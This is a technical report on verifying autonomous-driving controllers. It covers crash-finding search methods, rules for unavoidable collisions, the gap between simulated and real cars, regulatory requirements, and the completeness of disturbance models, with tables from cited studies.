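The team compared this with random choices from the start of the race, giving each method 2,000 simulated seconds and averaging the results of ten experiments. All five planners were conventional. Because many crashes were nearly identical, the team also grouped them by track position to count the distinct ones.

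| Planner | Crashes, random | Crashes, tree | Distinct, random | Distinct, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane Switcher | 83.4 | 254.0 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| Gap Follower | 65.6 | 176.8 | 26.4 | 46.9 |
| Disparity Extender | 73.4 | 342.5 | 12.4 | 26.8 |
| Frenet Planner | 201.4 | 423.3 | 23.3 | 69.3 |
| Graph Planner | 23.8 | 33.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

Distinct crashes are the fairer measure, since one bad state can produce many similar crashes. The tree found 1.1 to 3 times as many distinct crashes as random runs did. Its main advantage was in the second half of the track, which random runs seldom reached with the cars still close together. For the Frenet Planner, the tree found an average of 219.1 crashes there, compared with 2.0 for random runs.

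With the same budget, exhaustive search would have given a definite answer for the first nine seconds of the race and none for the rest of the lap. Running every sequence of nine one-second choices takes 1,022 simulated seconds with checkpoints, and ten choices take 2,046. If the random tree finds no crash, this shows only that the runs it simulated were safe. The search may never extend some saved states, because they may never be nearest to any random point.

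Early work on adaptive stress testing used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each branch from trial runs, to look for failures of aircraft collision avoidance. Koren and colleagues later searched for dangerous pedestrian behaviour at a crosswalk and found that a neural network trained by trial and error induced collisions more efficiently than tree search. Such a network can converge on one successful strategy and stop exploring others, so if it finds no failure, the tester learns little about the sequences it left untested.

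Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, apply tree search to streets in Hong Kong. They use SUMO, a traffic simulator that can save states and return to them. The search controls one car's steering and acceleration, while the others follow the simulator's driver model. At first it favours the action a with the highest value of

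Q(s, a) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the average reward after action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Later, or deep in the tree, the method subtracts this term, which favours actions with reliably good results.

In 2,000 runs, 85% of searches produced a collision. A version that didn't reward realistic driving produced one in 75.6% of searches, and there were no collisions when the car simply followed the driver model. These rates measure how well the search can make its own car collide with simulated drivers. They are not failure rates for a driving system, because no separate system was under test.

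Subtracting the term instead of adding it matters when a search finds no failure. When the term is added, the search eventually retries every action in a finite tree, because the bonus for an untried action keeps growing. Subtracting it makes an action that started badly fall further behind, so the search can abandon that action permanently, and even unlimited computing time would not guarantee finding a failure.

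Random sampling allows a conclusion, but a weak one. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li et al., 2025) tested a conventional planner in three situations by varying another driver's destination, with 75 episodes per method. Destinations chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier episodes to predict the most dangerous ones, led to collisions in 16%, 35% and 21% of episodes, compared with 0%, 12% and 3% for evenly spread random destinations.

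The random runs had a 0% collision rate in the same situation where the guided search had 16%. After 75 independent runs without a collision, a tester could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4% of random destinations lead to one. This is compatible with the guided result, because the guided search deliberately returned to a small dangerous region that the random runs alone would not have revealed.

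A search can also use the planner's code as a guide. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) combined changes between Apollo's driving modes, such as from following a lane to turning left at lights, with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours and traced them to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared. But the tests exercised only 63.22% of the decision outcomes in the planner's code, so they provide no evidence about the rest.

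*Dynasto* is closer to this report's subject because both controllers it tests are neural networks. A separate network, the opponent, learns to provoke collisions by choosing among the five manoeuvres, and a genetic algorithm then replays its successful sequences from other starting positions. With a budget of 4,000 evaluations, the combined method found 60% to 70% more genuine failures than the opponent alone. It found about 200 distinct failures for each controller, in about 12 patterns.

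An episode lasts up to 40 steps, so the opponent has 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, possible sequences of manoeuvres. With at most one change of manoeuvre there are only 785, and with at most two there are 60,065. If each evaluation is one episode, running the 785 sequences from one starting position would take a fifth of the budget. When a controller has many failures, guided search is the better way to collect them. After retraining, running all 785 sequences would show whether any of them still causes a failure, which guided search cannot do.

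### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

A test campaign that lets other vehicles do anything would return FAIL for every controller, because those vehicles can always cause a crash. According to Li and colleagues' 2025 review, analysts blamed other vehicles for 151 of 192 accidents generated by the testing tool AV-Fuzzer and 10 of 31 generated by DriveFuzz. In a third set, where the other cars started at random places and held a constant speed, other vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 accidents.

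An automated car may be able to avoid a collision that it would not be to blame for. If another driver runs a stop sign, that driver is at fault, but the car's controller might still have time to brake. The tester has to decide whether the requirement covers every collision the car could have avoided or only those it caused.

One solution is to forbid traffic behaviour that makes a collision unavoidable. In the Bosch and Cariad model, other cars may drive aggressively, provided that the tested car could still prevent a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². A list of sequences prepared in advance cannot enforce this rule, because whether a car cuts in too closely depends on the tested car's position, which depends on how the controller has responded so far.

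The tester can instead add a second monitor that checks whether other cars follow the rule. If one breaks it before the tested car has violated its requirement, the simulator stops the run and skips every sequence with the same opening. The report should give the number of skipped sequences, because a PASS does not cover them.

Humeniuk and colleagues apply a similar rule after each collision. When both cars are in the same lane, the safe distance between them is

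d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + v_f · r + 5 metres

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a is the braking rate of 5 m/s² and r is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the other car cut in or braked within this distance, the collision doesn't count as the controller's failure. At 25 m/s for both cars, the safe distance is 10 metres, which the following car covers in 0.4 seconds. If the follower is doing 29 m/s and the leader 20 m/s, it is about 55 metres.

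The rule applies regardless of which car closed the gap. If the tested controller tailgates and the car in front brakes, the braking counts as unfair and the tester discards the collision. A controller that always follows too closely could therefore have fewer recorded failures than a careful one. To prevent this, the tester can require the controller to keep a safe distance whenever it has the chance, and treat tailgating as a violation in its own right.

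A more direct way to test whether a collision was avoidable is to rewind the simulation and try to avoid it. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) went back two seconds from each collision and tried up to 100 other settings of the planner's parameters. If none avoided the collision, they handed the car to a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. The tested planner was conventional, but the other cars followed 50 learned policies chosen for their varied behaviour. They ran 15,000 tests in each scene.

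| Scene | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safe policy | No escape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the road | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With 50 policies that behaved much alike, the totals were only 100 and 23. Varied traffic therefore produced more collisions, and a larger share of them were avoidable. In one avoidable collision, the planner's field of view was too narrow, so it lost sight of a car that had stopped in a bend and accelerated into it.

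Neither method tries every possible escape, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a collision was unavoidable. The result also depends on the length of the rewind. The tested car drove at no more than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds were enough to stop, although stopping doesn't help against a car that drives straight at it. On a motorway, a car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 3.75 seconds to stop, so a two-second rewind would label many collisions unavoidable when the controller had made its mistake earlier.

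With checkpoints, the tester can search exhaustively, within set bounds, for a way the car could have avoided the collision. If the car can choose among five manoeuvres every half second, there are 5⁴ = 625 ways to drive the last two seconds, and trying them all takes 390 simulated seconds. One safe continuation proves that the collision was avoidable in the simulator. If all 625 end in a crash, the tester can load an earlier checkpoint and try again before deciding that the controller was not at fault.

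## How far the simulated plant can be trusted

Even if all 625 escape attempts end in a crash in the simulator, a real car with slightly better brakes might stop in time. Every verdict of a campaign describes only the simulated plant, and running more sequences cannot show that the real plant behaves the same way.

### When a verdict carries over

The margin argument for untested values also applies to the real system. If every real run stays within a distance ε of some simulated run, and ε is smaller than the smallest margin m in the campaign, the real system cannot violate the requirement.

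The cart's pole is allowed to lean up to 12 degrees. If it reaches 9 degrees in the worst simulated run, the margin m is 3 degrees. If real runs stay within ε = 2 degrees of simulated ones, the real pole never leans more than 11 degrees. If ε is 4 degrees, the real pole could reach 13, so the PASS doesn't settle whether the real cart is safe. The tester gets m from the campaign but has to measure ε on the real plant.

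A FAIL is easier to confirm than a PASS because one failing run on the real machine is enough. The tester can apply the same disturbances to the machine and see whether it fails too. A few passing runs don't refute the FAIL, though, since the real conditions never match the simulated ones exactly.

The gap can cause two kinds of error, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence and false alarms. If the real cart's motor responds 50 milliseconds late and the simulated one responds at once, a controller may balance the simulated pole but not the real one, which is false confidence. If the simulated rail has no friction, the simulated cart may drift out of bounds where a real cart would have stopped, which is a false alarm. False alarms are less dangerous, but they waste engineers' time and can lead to needless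 retraining.

### Sources of mismatch

Errors in the plant's dynamics include wrong values for mass, friction or tyre grip. A simulated car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s stops in 39 metres. If the real road allows only 7 m/s², the car needs almost 45 metres. An actuator delay missing from the model has a similar effect. At 25 m/s, brakes that respond 0.2 seconds late add 5 metres to the stopping distance.

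Errors in simulated sensor data are harder to express in metres. A slightly wrong shade of grey may change nothing, or it may determine whether a network detects a pedestrian. The simulated behaviour of other road users is another source of error. If simulated drivers always slow down to let the tested car merge, a controller that relies on this will pass, even if real drivers yield less often.

Numerical integration, the method by which the simulator advances the physics in small time steps, can cause either kind of error. For example, a frictionless hanging pole that makes small swings at 5 radians per second should keep swinging by the same amount. The simplest method calculates each step from the speed and force at its start, which multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 + ω²Δt²) per step, where ω is the swing rate and Δt the step length. Over ten seconds, the simulated swings grow twelvefold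 with steps of 0.02 seconds, but only by 28% with steps of 0.002 seconds. A related method that uses the speed and force at the end of each step shrinks the swings by the same factor. As with the faulty speeds in NAVSIM, checking repeatability won't reveal these errors.

Research covers these sources unevenly. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 84 deal only with perception and 21 only with actuation. None deals with localisation, the car's estimate of its own position.

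### Why learned controllers are more exposed

A network trained by trial and error in a simulator learns whatever earns reward there, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors. Suppose the integration method makes swings die away by themselves. A policy may then learn to do nothing about small swings. If the tester uses the same simulator, the swings also die away in every run of the campaign, and the result is a PASS even though the swings continue on the real plant.

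Engineers can make the same mistake when they tune a conventional controller on a faulty model. But they usually know which physical effects their design relies on, whereas a network can be trained without anyone stating them. Repeating the runs with the smallest margins at a shorter integration step is a check that takes little compute. The pendulum controller formula that Cyranka and colleagues studied would have failed it, because the pendulum could swing forever once the step was short enough.

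Networks that steer from images can also react to details that people overlook. According to the 2026 review, real and synthetic images can look alike and still produce different responses inside a network. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. Evidence about the simulator may also no longer apply, because the retrained network can steer the plant into states where nobody has compared simulation with reality.

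### The same tests on a small real car

In the review, 132 studies compare simulation directly with reality, mostly by looking at images, positions or speeds. Only eight report how often a system passed a test or a human had to take over. The review calls for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that count both kinds of disagreement.

One of the studies it covers, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), comes close. The researchers built a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, along with a simulated copy of the car and its indoor tracks. They tested two controllers. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other was a conventional controller that grouped depth readings into obstacles, planned a path and followed it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle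 or left its lane.

They also combined real and simulated testing in two ways. In one, the real car drove but its controller received only simulated sensor data. In the other, the controller received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows the number of failed runs.

| Test | Controller | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
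| Easy obstacles | Both | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles | Network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles | Conventional | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Conventional | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The network had learned from real images of the first room. With hard obstacles it failed every simulated run and no real one, but in the unfamiliar room it failed every real run and no simulated one. The simulator overstated failures in the first case and understated them in the second, so no fixed correction would have made its results reliable.

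For the conventional controller, the cause was perception. When the team gave it the obstacles' true positions, it passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The simulated car also turned left too sharply. Given the same steering commands, its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Unlike missed obstacles, this error probably did not change the driving test results, because a controller can use feedback to steer less when its car turns too sharply.

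The samples are small. If the conventional controller's true failure rate were the same in both settings, there would still be about a 4% chance that all four failures happened on the real car. Results from a toy-sized car indoors may also not hold for full-size cars on roads.

### A full-size car on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a Lincoln saloon driven by Apollo, whose perception software uses neural networks. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

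The team first simulated 1,294 versions with different timings, about 2% of which were unsafe. They then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on a track in California, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision, after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The unsafe run in the bottom row was a near miss. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian, but on the track it came within 1.94 metres.

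Even a failure rate of one in 15 among simulated passes could mean many dangerous versions, because the passes vastly outnumber the simulated failures. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 versions, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be real, and about 85 of the 1,268 passes would also be real failures. The figure of 85 is surely too high, because the team deliberately picked several passes close to failing cases, and the near miss was one of those. None of the five runs of clearly safe versions was unsafe. But even at a tenth of the rate, eight or nine of the passes would be dangerous.

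Estimating the real failure rate properly requires a statistical model of how simulated and real outcomes relate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example of such reasoning, which they describe as a first step, in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025).

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing estimates ε, the distance between real and simulated runs. The tester records a real run, including the disturbances that occurred, repeats it in the simulator and measures the distance between the two runs at the moment they differ most. The largest such distance over many recordings is the estimate of ε.

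Fremont and colleagues did this for four track runs, simulating each one five times with the pedestrian timings they had recorded. They used the Skorokhod distance, which measures differences in both position and timing. Two runs have a distance of 1 if they differ by 1 metre at a single moment, or if they differ only by a 1-second delay. The average distance between a track run and its simulations ranged from 5.1 to 10.9. The safest of the seven versions cleared the 2.5-metre limit by only 3.45 metres in simulation, less than any of these averages, so the transfer argument fails for all seven. The team concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

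The distances average only 0.9 to 1.4 over the whole run. These averages are useful for comparing simulators, but they cannot support a safety guarantee, because they can hide a brief deviation large enough to matter for a collision.

Part of the gap came from the experiment itself. For example, the team had to start the dummy by hand, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the model handled a slight slope badly. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on average because of Apollo's timing or internal randomness, and this variation limits how closely any simulation can match a real run.

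Recordings also can't prove an upper limit on the distance. If the largest distance in 300 independent recordings is ε, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of runs under the same conditions would exceed it. The transfer argument requires a limit that holds for every run, so this claim is too weak. It also covers only the conditions and the controller in the recordings.

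The tester can reduce the dependence on the controller by checking the simulator against the recording one step at a time. The simulator starts from each recorded state, applies the recorded action and predicts the state one quantum later. If the growth bound for neighbouring runs is small enough to be useful, it converts a limit on these one-step errors into a limit on the error over the whole run.

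Track time is the main constraint. Setting up Fremont and colleagues' tests took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes per run, the 21,025 driving sequences with two cars and at most one change of manoeuvre each would take 146 days without a break. A real car also cannot be restored to a checkpoint, so each sequence has to be driven from the start. A sensible sample for track testing would include the sequences with the smallest margins, where a small model error could reverse the verdict, and some chosen at random, which might reveal unexpected errors.

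### Model error as a disturbance

A tester who knows roughly how wrong the model may be can include that error in the campaign. Suppose the cart's real motor may be up to 10% stronger or weaker than the simulated one. The tester can add a choice of three motor strengths to the three weights. The number of sequences then depends on how often the strength may change.

| Motor strength | Sequences over ten steps |
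|---|---|
| Always as modelled | 59,049 |
| One of three values, fixed for the run | 177,147 |
| One of three values, at most one change | 3,365,793 |
| One of three values, free to change at every step | 3,486,784,401 |

Many model errors are fixed. For example, a motor that is 10% too weak usually stays that way for ten steps. A single fixed error takes little computation to test, but the number of campaigns multiplies with each one added. With four uncertain parameters and three values for each, the tester needs 81 campaigns to cover every combination. These campaigns can't share checkpoints, because runs with different parameters differ from the first step.

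A PASS then covers a family of plants, which is more likely to include one close to the real plant. But the family may also include plants that could not exist, and these can cause false alarms. For example, the manufacturer may never combine the heaviest pole with the weakest motor. The method also works only for errors that the tester can describe with a few numbers. A tester can easily weaken a simulated motor, but no short list of parameters covers every difference between a rendered street and a real one.

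### Several simulators

Repeating the campaign on a second simulator doubles the number of simulation runs. If the verdicts on a sequence differ, at least one simulator is wrong about it, and the tester knows to try that sequence on the real machine.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence when they can miss the same failures. Suppose two simulators each miss 10% of real failures. If their errors are independent, only 1% of failures escape both. But if a shared tyre model causes all the misses, both miss the same 10%, and the second simulator adds nothing. The 2026 review describes research in which combining simulators improved testing, but warns that this does not show that simulators that agree with each other also agree with reality. For a learned controller, the second simulator should at least be one the network was not trained in.

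### How much error a controller tolerates

A tester can ask how wrong the simulator would have to be before the controller failed, instead of how wrong it is. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of plant parameters for which every possible run meets the requirement.

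Their introductory example is a simulated racing car that has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. One parameter multiplies the effect of its steering commands, and another multiplies the effect of its speed commands. A trained network meets the requirement with the default values, but with certain other values it drives erratically and crosses a boundary.

Zhang and colleagues consider it intractable to calculate the whole tolerance set, because the network is a black box, the plant is random, and the set can have any shape, including separate pieces. They look instead for the smallest deviation that causes a failure, because small deviations are the most likely in practice. An outer search proposes parameter values. For each proposal, an inner search looks for the run that violates the requirement most severely or, if none does, the run that comes closest to violating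 it. The outer search uses the result to choose its next proposal.

If the smallest failing deviation the search finds is a 20% change in steering, the network fails under at least one change of that size. The search may have missed a smaller failing deviation, so the result doesn't guarantee that a 10% change is safe.

For a deterministic plant with a finite disturbance model, a full campaign could replace the inner search. With five motor strengths and five pole lengths, the cart would need 25 campaigns, or 1,476,225 sequences. The tester would then know for certain which of the 25 plants pass, but not whether plants with intermediate motor strengths or pole lengths would pass.

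Knowing how much simulator error a network tolerates is most useful when the gap between the simulator and the real car has also been measured. The small car's simulated left turns had a radius 45% too small. If a network failed once the radius was 20% off, a PASS in that simulator would be poor evidence about the real car. If it passed at every tested error up to 60%, the inaccurate turns would matter much less.

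### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, so even an exhaustive PASS in a credible simulator would be only part of the evidence. Once a vehicle is in service, they must monitor and report on its performance.

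The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, has no such provision. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but an official at the forum gave January 2027. The later date fits a notice from the United Nations (2026), which received the draft regulation under the 1958 agreement on 28 July and allows six months for objections. That period was still running in early December 2026.

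According to the 2026 review, the UN's earlier guidelines on testing automated driving recommend establishing credibility by comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the compared cases. For an exhaustive campaign, this means running some of the sequences on a real car and explaining why the results should hold for the thousands that were only simulated. EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, also requires manufacturers who rely on simulation to show that their virtual tools are credible.

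Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also combines virtual tests with physical checks. Its procedure permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car receives the exact position of every object. The conventional controller on the small car passed every run under that condition but failed half of its real runs with hard obstacles when it relied on its own sensor.

None of this sets a general numerical limit on ε. The review leaves to future research the questions of which discrepancies are acceptable for a given safety claim and how to establish such limits by experiment. Until then, manufacturers and assessors have to agree case by case on how closely a simulator must match the real car.

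## Disturbances the model leaves out

Even with a perfect simulator, a PASS would depend on the disturbance model. It means that the requirement holds if only the permitted sequences occur, and the campaign cannot test that condition. Nazaria, writing about conventional control software, states the condition as an assumption that the tester has specified "all and only the relevant scenarios". A PASS can mislead if relevant sequences are missing, and a FAIL can be meaningless if the model includes impossible demands. The same holds for a neural network, but the relevant disturbances are harder to list because a network may react to things that no engineer would think of as a disturbance.

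### How the condition fails

If the model leaves out an event, such as the cart's power cable snagging on the rail, none of the 59,049 runs will include it. A longer horizon or a finer grid of weights would not add it.

A disturbance missing from the model can be incorrect information from a person. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car's software queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The answer counts as a disturbance because it was an input the controller did not choose, but a tester who considers only faults and traffic might omit it.

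Testers deliberately leave out other sequences because they seem too rare. Suppose the cart carries its heaviest load in 1% of steps, independently of what came before, and the tester excludes every ten-step run with three or more such steps. The chance of such a run is about 1 in 8,800, so a cart that makes 10,000 runs a day would meet an excluded sequence about once a day. The tester therefore has to add up the probabilities of all excluded sequences and multiply the total by the expected number of runs.

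These calculations go wrong when faults share a cause. If two sensors each fail in 1 of 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 100 million runs. But if 5% of each sensor's failures come from a shared power supply, both fail in about 1 of 200,000 runs, 500 times as often. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, note that engineers can count redundant components as reducing risk only if the components share no failure modes or the statistical model accounts for the dependence.

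Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, treating them as four-way stops. The cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up and some replies came late. The power cut caused both the dark signals and the delays, so a test with one car, one dark signal and a prompt reply would have missed the problem.

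The tester can list the shared cause as a separate disturbance. In the 2013 fuel-control model, only one of the three sensors can be faulty at a time. Adding one disturbance in which all three fail together would raise the number of sequences from 4,023,955 to 9,512,605. Allowing the sensors to fail in any combination would raise it to 50,805,511.

A failure may also need more steps than the horizon allows. If the cart drifts 0.03 units further from the centre in every quantum, it crosses the limit of 2.4 units in the 81st, and a campaign with a horizon of 50 returns PASS. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a real case from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles drove around it safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it hit a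 pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. With one-second steps and a horizon of 120, a simulation starting when the car stopped would have ended 18 seconds too early. (The monitor would also have had to count collisions between other vehicles.)

### From a bounded result to unlimited time

Raising the horizon only postpones the problem. To remove it, the tester has to show something about the states in which the runs end.

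One way to rule out violations after the runs end is to show that every run ends in a set of states from which no permitted disturbance can ever cause one. The campaign cannot establish that the set has this property, so the property needs a separate proof. For the cart, the set might consist of states in which a clamp holds both cart and pole. A stationary car is not necessarily in such a set, as the Waymo stopped on the freeway shows. Engineers call a stable stop of this kind a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

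The other way is to show that the system keeps returning to states the tester has already covered. Let R be a set of states of the whole simulation that includes the starting state. Suppose every permitted run of h steps from every state in R meets the requirement and ends in R. The next h steps then also begin in R, so they meet the requirement and end in R, and so on without limit. In the simplest case, R contains only the starting state, and an ordinary campaign is enough if every run ends in that state.

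The simulation returns exactly to its starting state only if the disturbance generator does too. The 2013 fuel-control counts imply at most three faults per run. If the fault count carries over into the next 100 seconds, the generator has not returned to its starting state. If the count restarts, the result for unlimited time covers up to three faults in every 100-second block. That includes six faults within twelve seconds if three fall on each side of a boundary between blocks, but not four faults within one block.

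Real-valued states rarely repeat exactly, so R usually has to be a region. Covering that region requires a growth bound or a region analysis like the one for the taxiing aircraft.

A neural policy with memory makes this harder still. Suppose the cart and pole return to their starting positions and speeds every ten steps, while one number in the network's memory starts at 1 and grows by 1% with each return. If the network starts pushing the wrong way when that number exceeds 2, the failure comes after 70 returns, or 700 steps. A tester who compared only positions and speeds would see them repeat after ten steps and wrongly conclude that the controller would never fail.

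R therefore has to cover the network's memory as well. If the memory consists of 64 numbers, splitting each one's range in half gives 2⁶⁴ cells, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the memory is reset at a fixed point in the task, such as whenever a car parks, it returns to exactly the same state each time, and R then has to cover only the plant's variables. But engineers would also have to reset the memory when the controller is in use, which erases information that the network may need.

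### Disturbances that no controller could survive

A disturbance model can also permit too much. Suppose the model allows all the cart's sensors to go blank for any length of time, and allows the pole to start at rest, leaning 1 degree to either side. If the sensors are blank from the start, the controller receives the same input in both cases, so it pushes the same way in both. At small angles, identical pushes change the lean equally in both cases, so they don't affect the gap between the two leans. For a pole whose lean grows at a rate of 5 per second, that gap grows from 2 degrees to 2·cosh(5t) degrees after t seconds. It exceeds 24 degrees after 0.64 seconds, so in at least one case the pole must be past the 12-degree limit.

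Every deterministic controller, trained or hand-written, fails this test. The FAIL is correct but does not indicate a fault in the controller, and thousands of such results can make a useful counterexample hard to find. Similar cases are common in road traffic. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Driving tests therefore need a rule for unavoidable collisions.

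A tester who removes such sequences after seeing the controller fail on them can turn any FAIL into a PASS. It is safer to set the removal rule before the campaign, justify it without reference to the tested controller, as with the 0.64-second limit, and report how many sequences it removes.

### Hazard analysis

Manufacturers need some reason to believe that their list of disturbances is long enough, and hazard analysis is one source. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise in road vehicles even when no component is broken. According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the standard, engineers first identify hazardous behaviour, such as emergency braking for no reason, and then search for design weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. These conditions are candidates for the disturbance model.

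The analysis gives every entry on the list a documented reason. It cannot show that the engineers thought of everything, and the standard requires separate evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. This evidence can come from long road tests. If A is the highest acceptable rate of some hazardous event, the distance to drive without one is

D = −ln(α)/A

where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than A. For one event per 100 million miles and α = 5%, D is about 300 million miles. If an event occurs on the way, the test has failed, and engineers who modify the system have to start again. This is a heavy burden for a learned controller that its developers retrain often. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the driving. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and none could fully replace road tests.

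### Describing the operational design domain

A manufacturer can also formally describe where the system is meant to work. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a program that translates such a description into logic. A solver then checks whether the description contradicts itself and whether it covers a given situation.

One example is a parking assistant for curved spaces more than 12 metres long. Its description excludes surfaces with puddles or snow if the space is on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane. The solver correctly places a snow-covered shoulder outside the domain, but an icy shoulder falls inside it because the description omits ice. The solver cannot detect this omission, even when it applies the description without error.

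A smaller operating domain has fewer disturbances for a model to leave out. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, restrict their domain to one route through a shunting yard in Munich, in clear weather around midday. They argue that listing possible obstacles one by one "lacks completeness", so they use a cube in place of specific obstacles. They simulated eight situations with seven cube sizes each, from 0 to 3 metres, for a total of 56 closed-loop runs.

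The software stopped the locomotive for cubes of up to 1.5 metres on its own track beyond the first switch, but did not detect cubes of 2.5 and 3 metres there. Tests based on a list of animals and fallen branches would probably have missed this fault.

The cube can stand for many objects because the tested software detects obstacles with a conventional method. It groups points from a laser scanner and stops if any group lies in its path, whatever the object is. A neural network that detects obstacles in camera images may also react to colour and texture, so its response to a cube would be weaker evidence of how it would respond to a deer.

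### Coverage of recorded traffic

Recordings of real traffic can reveal events that experts overlooked. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures the coverage of recordings as the fraction of the model's scenario classes that they contain. If a model distinguishes three kinds of weather, four kinds of road and five manoeuvres, it has 60 classes, and recordings that contain 54 of them cover 90%. But if the model has no class for pedestrians, recordings without any pedestrians could still reach 100% coverage.

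In *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023) measure coverage of continuous quantities by plotting each recorded scenario as a point and counting a small ellipse around it as covered. They used 13,599 pairs of speeds from drone recordings, taken at the start and end of each scenario. The covered area grew more slowly as they added scenarios, and they extrapolated the curve to estimate the area that unlimited recording would cover. The recordings covered 81.52% of that estimated area.

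This percentage covers only two speeds, and its denominator is estimated from the same recordings. The estimate did not settle on a larger collection of about 1.6 million trajectories, because occasional recording errors kept adding new area. This makes completeness harder to argue, since a very rare event and a recording error can both appear as an isolated point.

### Estimating what has not been seen

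As with random test runs, about 3,000 independent traffic recordings have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a category that occurs in one recording in 1,000.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to German motorways in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes into categories, then estimated how many recordings they would need to be 95% confident of capturing every known category and one new one.

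| Known categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

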